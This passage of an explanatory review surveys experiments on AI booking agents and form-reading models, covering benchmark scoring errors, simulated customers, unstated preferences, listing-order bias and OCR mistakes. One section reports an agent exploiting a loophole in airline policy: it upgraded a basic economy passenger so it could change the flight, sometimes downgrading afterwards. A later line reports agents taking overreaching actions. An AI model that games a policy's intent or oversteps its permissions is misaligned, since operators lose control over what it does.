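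The check on the agent's messages can also be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of several agent tests, describes a customer who asked to cancel two reservations and wanted to know the total cost of her other flights. The correct total was $708 ($402 plus $306), but the test required the figure $1,628, which included the reservations she was cancelling, so the agent failed even though it had made every change correctly.

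Researchers can look for such cases by reading the logs. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), two language models received the conversation, the policy and the answer key for each failed airline run. They classified a failure as the test's fault only if the agent had followed the policy, the agent had reasonably satisfied the customer, and a fault in the task best explained the failure. Because this procedure examines only failed runs, it can find those that the test wrongly failed but not those it wrongly passed.

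Later versions of the test have corrected many faulty tasks, but not all. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reports that the revised test still contains some tasks that no agent can solve and others with more than one defensible result. It also argues that the usual way of combining scores overstates the performance of some models.

### The basic economy workaround

The best-known dispute over the scoring of an airline task concerns Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The task was another request to change a basic economy flight, and the correct response under the test's scoring was to refuse. The agent noticed that, under the policy, basic economy passengers could upgrade to a higher cabin and passengers in higher cabins could change their flights. It upgraded the customer first and then changed the flights, which counted as a failure.

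Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)". Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a longer technical report, discusses the episode under the heading "Policy loophole discovery in agentic tasks". According to the system card, the policy was meant to prevent the result that the agent achieved. In some versions of the plan, the agent could also move the customer back to the cheaper cabin afterwards.

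The system card adds that the model found the workaround without being told to look for one, and that using it lowered the model's score. When Anthropic reworded the policy to explicitly rule out every way of making a change, the model stopped using the workaround, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*.

Both descriptions are defensible. Each step complied with the written policy, and a paid upgrade may suit the airline as well. Moving the customer back down afterwards looks much more like evasion. In the original example from 2024, cancelling and rebooking a basic economy ticket was the right answer, so the test isn't consistent about workarounds. The case is therefore better evidence of an ambiguous policy than of an error by the agent.

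A real airline's rules will contain similar gaps. An agent that finds one may cost the airline money if it works for the airline. If it works for the traveller, it may save them a fare or buy an upgrade that the airline later refuses to honour.

### Simulated and real customers

The simulated customer causes some failures. Barres and colleagues had people review 100 airline conversations and found errors by the simulated customer in 47. In 13, the error made the task impossible to complete, for example because the customer asked for something that contradicted its own instructions. If that rate held across the whole test, even a perfect agent would score about 87%.

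Li and colleagues later used a newer model and stricter instructions, and found fewer problems. Two language models examined 19,390 replies by simulated users and flagged 6.3% as containing an unsupported claim or a contradiction. In the hotel tasks, they flagged 4.3%. Human reviewers who checked samples agreed with only about half of the flags and found neither kind of error in the unflagged replies, so the true rate is probably lower.

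A simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The simulated users were more cooperative than the people and more like one another. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. Language models also tended to rate the agent more favourably than people did. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) likewise concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people.

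Yao and colleagues reasonably argued that some flaws in the simulated user are realistic, because real customers also forget details and approve things without checking. Thinkingbox, however, excludes many careless users by design. Its simulated users never misremember a date, change their minds or lose patience. Someone booking a family holiday may do all three in one conversation, so an agent's success rate with the public could be well below its Thinkingbox score.

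Simulated users' mistakes lower the agents' scores, but their cooperation probably raises them. Finding the net effect requires testing the same agents with real customers.

### Why the scores don't give the cost to travellers

These experiments don't measure an agent's failure rate or the average cost of a failure for real travellers, so we can't multiply the two to get an expected loss per booking.

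The agents' failure rates depend on the mix of tasks. τ-bench has many requests that conflict with the airline's rules, because its designers wanted to test whether agents follow rules. Li and colleagues built their tasks from patterns in real companies' support cases, but they say the tasks aren't a representative sample of such work. If most real bookings are simple, an agent that fails half of the hotel tasks might fail far less often in practice.

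The scores also don't measure how much harm each failure does. Rabanser and colleagues graded violations as low, medium or high in severity, but a language model assigned the grades, and they don't correspond to sums of money.

Some harm doesn't affect the score. In 477 of Thinkingbox's 507 tasks, the scoring program checks only the databases. An agent could cancel the right room, tell the guest that the booking still stands, and pass, even though the guest would then arrive to find she had no room.

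The simulations also end when the conversation ends, so they can't show whether a traveller would notice a wrong date in time to cancel for free or only at the airport.

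## Experiments on requests that leave preferences unstated

In most of the tests above, the customer's instruction had only one correct result, but real booking requests rarely do. Someone who asks for "a hotel near the conference" probably also cares about price, noise, breakfast and cancellation terms, but listing all of this would take about as long as booking the room. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why requests are incomplete. People start before they have worked out what they want, discover some wishes only during the conversation, and often hint at a wish instead of stating it.

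An agent can fill gaps in a request by guessing, inferring preferences from the user's past behaviour, or asking. It can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, counts this separately from asking and from failing to notice the gap. A user can correct a wrong assumption in a research report by requesting a new version, but has to spot one in a travel booking before the agent pays for a non-refundable ticket.

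### One cheap flight, three bookings

Suppose a traveller in Boston types, "Book me a cheap flight to Denver on Friday." She plans to check a bag but doesn't mention it. The agent finds three flights, invented here:

| Flight | Fare | Checked bag | Trip to the airport | Total | Journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:50 a.m., one stop | $120 | $70 | $45 taxi | $235 | 8 hours |
| 10:15 a.m., one stop | $165 | Included | $5 train | $170 | 7.5 hours |
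| 11:00 a.m., nonstop | $210 | $35 | $5 train | $250 | 4.5 hours |

The 5:50 flight has the lowest fare, but the 10:15 flight costs the least overall. The nonstop is the cheapest flight that doesn't take up most of the day, which is what many people mean by "cheap". The agent could defend choosing any of the three.

The agent could settle the choice by asking her two questions. The first is whether she is bringing a bag, because without one the 5:50 flight is cheaper than the 10:15 in total cost ($165) as well as in fare. The second is whether she would pay $80 more than the price of the 10:15 flight to save three hours, which the agent can't ask until it has searched and seen the prices.

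### How many preferences agents uncover

UserBench tests whether agents find out preferences that users haven't stated. Each task is a trip that needs at least two kinds of booking (flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars or restaurants). GPT-4o plays the traveller, who at first gives only basic details such as the dates. The traveller hints at other preferences, one at a time, when the agent asks about a relevant subject. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight mentions having a packed schedule. If the agent elicits no preferences for several turns, the traveller volunteers a hint.

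For each booking, the agent searches a list of 18 options and picks one. Three of the 18 satisfy every preference, and one of those three is the best value. The other 15 break at least one preference or are irrelevant, such as a flight to the wrong city.

Qian and colleagues tested 11 models. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at asking about preferences, but its questions uncovered only 26% of them, and the traveller volunteered another 8%. GPT-4o's choices met every preference 36% of the time, the highest rate of any model. The average was about 22%, while picking at random from the 18 options would succeed 17% of the time. These figures are for single bookings, so the share of whole trips without a mistake was probably lower.

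Claude Sonnet 4 learned more about the traveller than GPT-4o did but made worse choices, so learning preferences and using them are partly separate skills. In another version of the test, agents could submit several options for each booking. GPT-4o then included a suitable option 73% of the time, even though it learned only 15% of preferences, down from 27%. Offering several options can therefore make up for not knowing what the traveller wants, as long as the traveller makes the final choice.

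Allowing longer conversations didn't reliably help. Many models repeated themselves or wandered off the subject, and the smaller ones tended to guess early.

### Newer models choose better but often don't book

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 67 of the UserBench trips with 20 newer models. Each trip needed two bookings, with four preferences for each booking. A choice earned full credit if it was the best option, 80% if it was another option that met every preference, and nothing if it failed to meet a preference. The table shows how often each model made a final choice and, separately, how good its choices were.

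| Model | Bookings with a final choice | Average credit per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 92.5% | 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.0% | 94.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.7% | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.3% | 96.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.1% | 95.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 40.5% | 94.9% |

GPT-6 Astra's average credit of 95.5% means at most 4.5% of its choices broke a preference. It could have earned this score by choosing only in easy cases, since it left more than half of the bookings open. But Gemini 3.7 Flash chose almost every time and did nearly as well, so leaving hard cases open can't explain most of the improvement since 2025.

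Part of the improvement may come from changes to the test. Qian and colleagues deliberately corrupted some search results, whereas Deng and colleagues' agents always received the complete list. The newer test also used a different model to play the traveller, and yet another when testing Opus 5.5.

The open bookings are harder to interpret. In at least 74% of them, the agent had mentioned the best option but never recorded it as the final choice. Its instructions said that a choice was irreversible and that it should learn enough before committing, but not that an open booking would score zero. The agent may have done its job if the traveller only wanted advice, but a traveller who expected it to book the flight would be left without a ticket.

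The kind of traveller also affected how often agents made a final choice. They made one for 79% of bookings with a neutral traveller, but for only 53% with a traveller who wanted to compare alternatives and see evidence. The quality of the choices hardly changed.

Users form some preferences only when the agent mentions a relevant detail. *ACCORD* (2026) tested agents on such preferences in simulated travel and shopping. For example, a traveller might realise that she needs a checked bag only when the agent shows her a fare that includes one. Other travellers wanted something unavailable, and the agent had to discover this and work out an alternative with them. The best of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, received 81% of the available credit on travel preferences but met all of them on only 21% of trips, which had about 11 preferences each. It scored 88% on fixed preferences that it could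 learn by asking, but 65% on those that depended on its mentioning the right detail and 61% on those that required an alternative. All five models are now old, but even a more capable agent can't ask directly about a preference the user hasn't formed yet.

### How much failure comes from unclear instructions

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured how much clearer instructions help. They used OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks, and ran each task three times under four conditions:

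- the original instruction
- a clarified instruction, which spelled out what counted as success
- the original instruction with up to five retries after a failure
- the same retries, with a simulated user explaining what had gone wrong

Each cell below gives the average success rate, followed by the share of tasks that the agent completed in all three runs.

| Model | Original | Clarified | Retries only | Retries with explanation |
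|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58% / 45% | 68% / 58% | 65% / 56% | 73% / 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% / 61% | 73% / 67% | 73% / 67% | 77% / 71% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 51% / 36% | 56% / 38% | 62% / 50% | 73% / 63% |

Clarifying the instructions removed about a quarter of GPT-5's failures and a tenth of the other two models' failures, so unclear instructions caused only some of the failures. The true effect of ambiguity may be smaller, because the researchers based the clarified instructions on the program that scored the tasks. Some of the gain could come from knowing what the program checked.

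The explanations added 4 to 10 percentage points to what retries alone achieved. However, the agents never chose to ask questions. The simulated user knew why each failed attempt had gone wrong and gave explanations only after a failure, like an employee correcting a draft. Non-refundable bookings don't allow such retries, so the clarified instruction is the closer comparison for them.

*AM-Bench* (2026) estimated how much agents would improve if they received the information they requested. Success would rise by about 15 percentage points when the goal was missing or ambiguous, but compliance with the constraints would rise by only 4.5 points when the instruction left one out. If the same holds for travel, asking will help more with a missing destination than with an unstated dislike of early flights. That is unfortunate for booking agents, because a search can't run without a destination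 but can still return a 5:50 a.m. departure when the traveler's dislike is unstated.

### Learning from what the user did before

An agent that already knows the user's habits could avoid many questions. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues described earlier, an agent predicted a user's next flight choice from five previous ones. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) trained a small model to plan trips from records of a user's behaviour, without asking for preferences. On TravelPlanner, a separate test, 9% of the model's plans met every requirement, compared with 0.6% for the much older GPT-4 Turbo. TravelPlanner's requests include the user's own requirements, though, so this result is weak evidence of how well the model infers unstated ones.

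Past behaviour can also show when a user wants to be consulted. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, asked 15 people to decide whether an agent should buy automatically, check first, or not buy in a series of simulated clothing purchases and hotel bookings. The participants often disagreed with one another, but each was fairly consistent. Given 30 to 40 of a person's decisions, a simple statistical model predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase, with a median accuracy of 79%.

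What the model learned about clothes didn't carry over to hotels. For the one person who judged all 270 cases, the model scored between 0.83 and 0.91 within one kind of purchase but about 0.32 when it moved from one kind to the other. That person was also one of the paper's authors, so the finding needs repeating with more people. It is still plausible, since someone who always books nonstop flights on her employer's account may accept a stop to save $80 on a holiday.

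An agent can remember a preference and still fail to use it at the right time. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested how well four memory systems handled users' preferences about how an agent works with them. Systems that searched a store of past conversations did no better than an agent with no memory, and sometimes failed to retrieve a preference they had saved. A system that kept notes in files did better, but still applied preferences where they didn't belong.

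### When the order of the listings decides

If the user gives no preference and the agent doesn't ask, features of the web page can determine what it buys. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues tested this in a mock online shop (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, 2025). Each page showed eight similar products in two rows of four. The researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, and told the agent to choose something suitable for a typical person.

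A product's position on the page had a large effect on how often agents chose it. A neutral shopper would choose each of eight identical products 12.5% of the time. According to the researchers' statistical model, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product 4.5% of the time if it were in the bottom right corner and about a quarter of the time if it were in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favored products in the left-hand column, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favored those on the right. Similar biases appeared when agents received a plain list of product data, as many booking agents do, instead of a page.

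Labels also affected agents' choices. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" label raised that rate to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8% and 9%. Labels saying that few items were left had little effect or slightly lowered the rate.

The same models almost never made a mistake when the user specified a budget, colour or brand. Telling them to ignore position barely reduced their position bias. Also telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by "Overall Pick", though some position bias remained. Stating a preference therefore works better than warning the agent about a bias. A vague preference can still lead to the wrong booking, since an agent told to prioritise price might well buy the 5:50 flight to Denver.

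These three models are from 2025, and biases can change quickly. After one update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the top row instead of the bottom. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that agents still favoured the first product listed when prices were equal. For price-sensitive models, however, being first was worth at most 3.2% of the price, or about $13 on a $400 ticket. For GPT-4o mini it was worth 14%, or $56, and for two models that largely ignored price, more than 80%. With a price-sensitive model, then, list order mainly affects the choice between flights that cost nearly the same, though the traveller may still care which one she gets, because two $400 flights can leave 12 hours apart.

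The company running the agent (its operator) can also influence the choice. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator's instructions gently encouraged it. Although agents tend to avoid products that a website labels as sponsored, they may favour them when their operator asks. The most effective short user request cut such recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models, but users have to suspect a problem to make that request.

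### How much an agent should ask

Agents should ask more often because they rarely do so when people would want them to. In Shimizu and colleagues' experiment, people chose "check first" in about half of the cases, while the 16 models did so in 4%. Even when a product suited the user, had a normal price and could be returned, 37 of 63 human judgments were against buying it automatically. When the available information showed that a product was a poor match for the user's taste, the models still bought it 89% of the time. They almost never exceeded a stated price limit, which suggests that they follow explicit limits much better than softer preferences.

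This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers told the models that the user wanted only necessary interruptions, but the people were playing a role and didn't have to put up with the interruptions they asked for. Still, Shimizu and colleagues cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own.

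Agents also stop asking too soon. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) studied agents that turn questions into database queries, and found that forcing them to ask more made their answers considerably more accurate, though the extra questions became less useful. Agents made to ask ten questions spent about five on real ambiguities, three on unimportant matters, and two on things the user couldn't answer.

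Those wasted questions are the main argument against having agents ask more, because an agent that asks about everything leaves the user to do most of the work. ACCORD tested making agents decide before each step whether to consult the user. The stronger models behaved much as before and did no better. The weaker ones asked so many questions that they ran out of turns, and the share of trips that Llama 3.1 70B completed fell from 96% to 23%. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that results often levelled off or got worse as agents asked more questions, partly because the answers brought in irrelevant information.

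Users may also answer carelessly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), agents working under user-written rules took 148 overreaching actions, 133 of which users had approved.

Neither side's evidence supports a fixed number of questions. Agents do better when they choose their questions well, and training seems to improve this more than instructions do. The model trained in *Asking What Matters* matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of 3.0 questions to GPT-5's 5.1. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked questions about 86% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether a question was needed in 84% of all cases. Other methods asked questions about as often but were worse at telling vague instructions from clear ones.

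An agent that can't tell how much a traveller minds being asked can still check whether any likely answer would change the booking, which is a simpler test than the earlier formula. In the Denver example, the questions about the bag and the extra $80 pass this test. Asking whether the traveller prefers an aisle seat fails it if all three flights have one at no extra charge, so the agent can wait to ask until she has chosen a flight.

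## Experiments on reading data from forms, invoices and reports

A form-processing agent has to read each value correctly and put it in the right field. It rarely has to guess what its user wants, because most of what it needs is on the page. Researchers can measure its accuracy more easily than they can measure preferences, since a person can check every field against the document.

### Two ways to read a page

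The older method uses OCR first and a language model second. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OCR or Not?*, describe a version from the business software company SAP:

1. An OCR engine finds the characters in the page image and records their positions.
2. The software writes the characters out as plain text, with spaces to keep columns roughly in place.
3. A language model receives this text along with a schema, which lists the fields to fill and the format of each.
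4. The model returns a value for each field and a row for each line item, meaning each product or service on the document.

The language model receives text from the OCR engine, not the page itself. If the engine turns a 5 into an S or runs two columns together, the model has only the faulty text to work from.

In the newer method, a single model produces the field values directly from the page image. The software divides the image into small patches and converts them into numbers, which the model processes together with the schema. The model can use visual details that plain text loses, such as the lines of a table or a box around the total. But there is no separate transcript, so a reviewer can't easily tell whether the model misread a digit or picked the wrong number.

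Developers can also give the model both the image and the OCR text.

### How readings go wrong

Models can confuse characters that look alike. Shen and colleagues describe a case in which a model read the part number KL-840I as KL-8401, and another in which it returned MHX-1147Y with Greek letters in place of Latin ones. The Greek and Latin letters look the same on screen, so a clerk would see nothing wrong, but a search of the parts database would find no match.

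Reading the page again often doesn't expose such mistakes. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singaporean bank OCBC, had two models read each document five times and found that many errors were the same every time. The models' stated confidence was little help either. In random pairs of one correct and one wrong value, the correct value had the higher confidence only 54% to 74% of the time, depending on the model and documents, while chance would give 50%.

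A model can also read every character correctly and still put a value in the wrong field. In another SAP case, the correct quantity was 3, but the model entered 12, the value from a neighbouring row.

Models also leave out values. One delivery note had its number, 4578, under the heading "Supplier Detail" without a label, and the model left the field empty. In long documents, models omit whole rows. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on documents of more than 50 pages. On average, about 84% of the values it returned were right, but it returned only about 27% of the values it should have. A clerk who checked only the rows in the output would find few errors and would not notice the missing rows.

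Dates and amounts depend on local conventions. "1.250" means one thousand two hundred and fifty in Germany and one and a quarter in the United States. Dates can be hard to read even when the layout is fixed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested eleven systems on 750 computer-generated cheques and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's score dropped sharply on the date field.

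A model can also invent a value. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the characteristic failure on crowded forms, where a model fills in a field that the applicant left blank. A subtler error is to replace the text on the page with more usual text. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed four models a speech bubble containing the non-word "cirto". All four read it as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three attempts.

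*When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, explains that these models combine what they see with what the language makes likely. This helps with clean, modern text but can cause errors when the print is badly damaged. On an invoice, correcting a misspelled product description does little harm, but changing the supplier "Jonson Ltd" to "Johnson Ltd" could put the invoice under another company's name.

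### Three scores for the same invoice

Researchers can score a reading by character, by field or by whole document. The character error rate compares the machine's text with the correct text:

character error rate = (wrong characters + missing characters + extra characters) ÷ characters in the correct text

Field accuracy is the share of fields with the right value. Document accuracy is the share of documents with no wrong fields. The table applies all three to an invented invoice with 1,500 characters and 20 fields.

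| Mistake | Characters right | Fields right | Whole invoice right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong digit in the account number | 99.93% | 19 of 20 | No |
| Ten wrong letters in the small print | 99.33% | 20 of 20 | Yes |
| Subtotal entered as the total | 100% | 19 of 20 | No |
| Invoice date and due date swapped | 100% | 18 of 20 | No |

The scores differ because most characters on a page don't belong to any field, and because the step after OCR can pick the wrong value even when the OCR is perfect. Longer fields are also more likely to contain an error. If a model reads 99% of characters correctly and its errors are independent, it will get an 18-character account number entirely right only about 83% of the time. Document accuracy is lower still because every field has to be right. In the earlier example, 99% accuracy per field left 18% of invoices with an error.

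Many studies report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of returned values that are correct) with recall (the share of correct values that the model returned):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that returns 10 of an invoice's 20 line items, all of them correct, has a precision of 100%, a recall of 50% and an F1 score of 67%.

Scoring rules can change the results considerably. In one SAP case, the page showed the item number "002" but the answer key had "2", so the model lost the point even though it had copied the number correctly. Zhang and colleagues give credit for correctly leaving a field blank, so an agent that left every field blank would still earn points on a half-empty form. They also score each document and average the scores, which is different from counting the documents with no errors.

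### Image, text or both

Shen and colleagues tested 11 models on about 1,000 business documents in at least nine languages, divided into a supply-chain set and a finance set. Each model received the page image, the text from SAP's OCR engine, or both. The table gives the average F1 score across the two sets for seven of the models.

| Model | Image only | OCR text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.8% | 74.1% | 75.6% |
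| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 74.3% | 73.6% | 75.2% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 71.5% | 66.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 70.1% | 72.8% | 73.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.2% | 72.8% | 71.6% |
| Pixtral Large | 63.1% | 73.3% | 70.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.1% | 70.1% | 71.5% |

Shen and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that powerful models may not need OCR. Seven of the 11 models did better with OCR text than with the image, and the exceptions were Nova Pro and the three Gemini models. The averages also combine two sets of documents with very different results. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 87.3% on images of supply-chain documents but 66.4% on images of financial ones. It did better on the financial documents with OCR text (69.8%), so a company that processes such documents would have had reason to keep its OCR engine.

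The two methods also produced different errors. Models misread more characters when they had only the image, but they made fewer mistakes overall because they less often confused which value belonged in which field. This fits the idea that plain text loses the layout. The breakdown is rough because language models sorted the errors by cause. For example, they attributed the KL-840I mistake to confusion with the quantity field, although the model reading the document had clearly mistaken a letter for a digit.

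Clearer instructions and field descriptions raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's image-only average from 76.8% to 78.9%. The researchers had based these changes on errors in the same two sets they used to measure the gain, so it may be smaller on new documents.

All 11 models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current error rates. The weak image reading of models such as Claude 3 Opus is probably the most outdated part of the result.

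### Invoices: from 65% to 99%

*Invoice Information Extraction* (Yashwant, Paikray and colleagues, 2025) compares two tools on 102 digital and scanned invoices. LlamaExtract translates the invoice into English if necessary and uses a language model to fill in the schema. Docling analyses the page's layout and tables, and fixed rules then assign the values to fields.

LlamaExtract got 94% of fields right and Docling 63%. On line items, the figures were 91% and 58%. Docling did well on invoice numbers (90%) but got only 60% of tax amounts, net amounts and currency formats right. LlamaExtract's errors came mainly from varied item descriptions and unusual formats for numbers, dates and currencies.

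Docling's score depends on the rules that assigned the values as well as on how well it reads characters, so the result doesn't show that it reads characters badly. Better rules might have closed some of the gap. A score of 94% still means more than one wrong field, on average, in a 20-field invoice.

An older kind of system did worse on some of the most important fields. In *From Chaos to Automation*, Kurowski, Lu and Reijers (2025) built an automated data entry tool and tested it on invoices from a Dutch company that services laboratory equipment. The tool cleans up the scan, reads it with the free OCR engine Tesseract, and corrects the text with a spell checker and GPT-3.5. It then looks for account numbers, dates and totals by pattern matching, and uses GPT-3.5 to extract the invoice number and the seller.

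| Field | Method | Correct, out of 40 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | GPT-3.5 | 90% |
| Seller | GPT-3.5 | 83% |
| Bank account number | Pattern matching | 80% |
| Invoice date | Pattern matching | 80% |
| Total amount | Pattern matching | 65% |

The system often misread account numbers because it confused 0 with O. Some totals were wrong because the invoice had several amounts labelled as a total and the tool returned more than one. In a separate comparison, GPT-3.5 did better than pattern matching on both fields, so the low scores are partly due to the choice of method.

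The 80% for account numbers is based on only 40 invoices, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. Even the low end is higher than the OCR engine's character accuracy would suggest, which Kurowski and colleagues put at about 94% for digits and 98% for letters. A Dutch account number has 12 digits and 6 letters, so if errors were independent, only 0.94^12 × 0.98^6, or 42%, of account numbers would be read correctly. The errors probably cluster on poor scans, as in the earlier example of faded invoices, though the engine's accuracy may also have been measured on harder material.

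The same tool found every email address and phone number in a test on 40 computer-generated CVs. Those files had no blur or scanning noise, so results from generated documents, including the cheques in Patel and colleagues' study, may not carry over to real scans.

Newer models do much better on invoices. ExtractBench has 370 documents of 67 types, including tax forms, insurance claims and lists of creditors. On receipts and invoices, Claude Opus 4.8 had an F1 score of 99.2%, GPT-5.5 98.2% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 97.1%. The first two worked as coding agents, which could inspect the file, write scripts and revise their output. On crowded forms, GPT-5.5 scored 95.1%, but Claude Opus 4.8 fell to 81.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 78.8%.

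Only part of that drop consists of silent errors. Across the whole test, Claude Opus 4.8 returned nothing for 34 documents and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 43, usually because the document or its schema exceeded a limit, and each counted as zero. An office would notice an empty result, so these failures mostly cause delay.

The test results call for some caution because Zhang and colleagues work for the company that sells LlamaExtract, whose top version ranks first overall. For many of the real documents, they also accepted a value as correct when several extraction systems agreed on it, so the answer key could include mistakes that those systems shared.

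### A model and a person on the same reports

Some documents are easy to read but hard to interpret. In *Who Fails Where?*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) had three language models and a clinical research assistant each turn 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis from a Canadian clinic into a table with 185 fields per report. The researchers scored the results against answers that an expert sonographer had checked.

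The best model, gpt-oss-20b, got 86.0% of fields right, and the other two got 80.5% and 78.9%. The research assistant got 98.4%. On an average report, that means about 26 wrong fields for the best model and three for the assistant. The best model's accuracy was also less predictable, falling below 65% on a few reports.

Its accuracy depended heavily on the kind of field:

| Kind of field | Number of fields | gpt-oss-20b's accuracy |
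|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2 | 97.3% |
| Numbers | 6 | 92.7% |
| Free text | 19 | 80.0% |
| Categories | 157 | 77.3% |

These figures average about 78% when weighted by the number of fields, but the paper reports an overall score of 86% and doesn't explain the difference.

The model left out findings, mishandled negation (as in "no nodule seen") and matched medical terms to the wrong category. The assistant rarely misunderstood the medicine but broke the rules for data entry, for example by reading a nodule's three dimensions correctly but not splitting them across three fields.

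Li, Deslandes and colleagues therefore suggest letting the model draft the table and having people focus on the fields that need interpretation. This is sensible, but dates and numbers make up only eight of the 185 fields. If a person still has to check all the text and category fields, the model's good results on dates save little work. Telling the model which seven fields mattered most barely helped, raising its average from 87.0% to 88.8%.

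The researchers used small models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so that patients' reports could stay on a local computer. A larger model might handle negation much better, so the 77.3% isn't a reliable estimate for the leading commercial systems. It is more relevant to clinics that have to process records on their own machines. The models received text taken directly from PDF files, so the 97.3% on dates doesn't reflect errors from reading scans or handwriting.

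### What the strongest models still misread

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on 544 simple questions they had written. Most people can answer each one in a minute or two, and many are about images. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

The models were less reliable when they had to be right every time. The questions come in groups of four variations on one task, and a model passes a group only if it answers all four correctly on every one of four attempts. On the groups about visual perception, the averages were 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 77% for Gemini 4 Neon, 70% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 62% for Claude Fable 5.2.

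Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of all wrong answers from the 18 models, but most had little to do with reading text. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of wrong answers, miscounted objects 23%, and all other visual mistakes, including misread text, about 19%. Position also matters on forms, where an agent has to see which box a tick belongs to, but the test doesn't measure that directly.

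Reading text in images was still among the models' weakest skills, though it was one of the easiest for people. More time to reason helped less with this skill than with others. It raised the average group score by 5.7 percentage points on reading text, compared with 28.5 points on following strict instructions. Longer reasoning does not necessarily correct a misread digit.

Models scored even lower on Su and colleagues' test. Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max solved 62.7% of the test's questions about text in images and GPT-6 Astra solved 58.0%, even though a question counted as solved if any of three attempts was correct.

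Neither test gives an error rate for ordinary paperwork. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one earlier model had got it wrong, and Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably. Also, most of the images in the Google test were computer-generated.

Models can score low on these tests and still score 97% to 99% on receipts and invoices. An ordinary invoice is mostly clean print and familiar words, so a model that relies on context will usually read it correctly. Context helps much less with an account number or a part code such as KL-840I, where any other character would look just as plausible. The remaining errors may therefore be mostly in those fields, although none of these studies tested this in the newest models. A company can check this on its own scans by scoring account numbers and codes separately from other fields.

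## Experiments that follow an error into later steps

The accuracy tests in the previous section stop once the agent has filled in the fields. Other experiments continue through the later steps that use those values, where an error may disappear, stay the same or turn into a different one that is harder to detect.

### How a garbled date became a valid one

*From Pixels to Pairs* (Anvari, 2026) separates mistakes that OCR causes from those a language model makes by itself. Five small open models extracted fields from receipts and forms, working from a correct transcript and then from the output of three OCR engines. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with the most accurate engine, PaddleOCR.

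| Documents | Fields found, correct text | Fields found, OCR text | Exact values, correct text | Exact values, OCR text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 347 short receipts | 99.5% | 99.4% | 68.7% | 57.4% |
| 100 long receipts | 90.5% | 69.3% | 87.4% | 48.6% |
| 47 forms | 63.3% | 57.0% | 50.4% | 24.8% |

On the short receipts, OCR errors barely changed how many fields the model found, but they lowered the share of exactly right values by 11 percentage points. A company that only counted empty fields would miss this drop. Even with a correct transcript, the model got 31% of these values wrong, perhaps partly because the scoring penalises some formatting differences.

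In 10 of 27 comparisons, the model that did best on correct text did not do best on OCR text, so a company should test models on its own scans before choosing one.

Anvari illustrates four ways in which OCR damage reached Qwen's output:

| Damage | On the page | In the OCR text | In the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost label | "TA #: T07281A" | The number without its label | No such field |
| Misread value | Olive9 Pharmacy | Ylive9 Pharmacy | The misspelled name |
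| Shifted order | A snack at 7.000 and a total of 88.000 | 88.000 next to the snack | Wrong prices for three of the four items |
| Garbled date | 7/6/2016 | 7/0z018 | 7/02/2018 |

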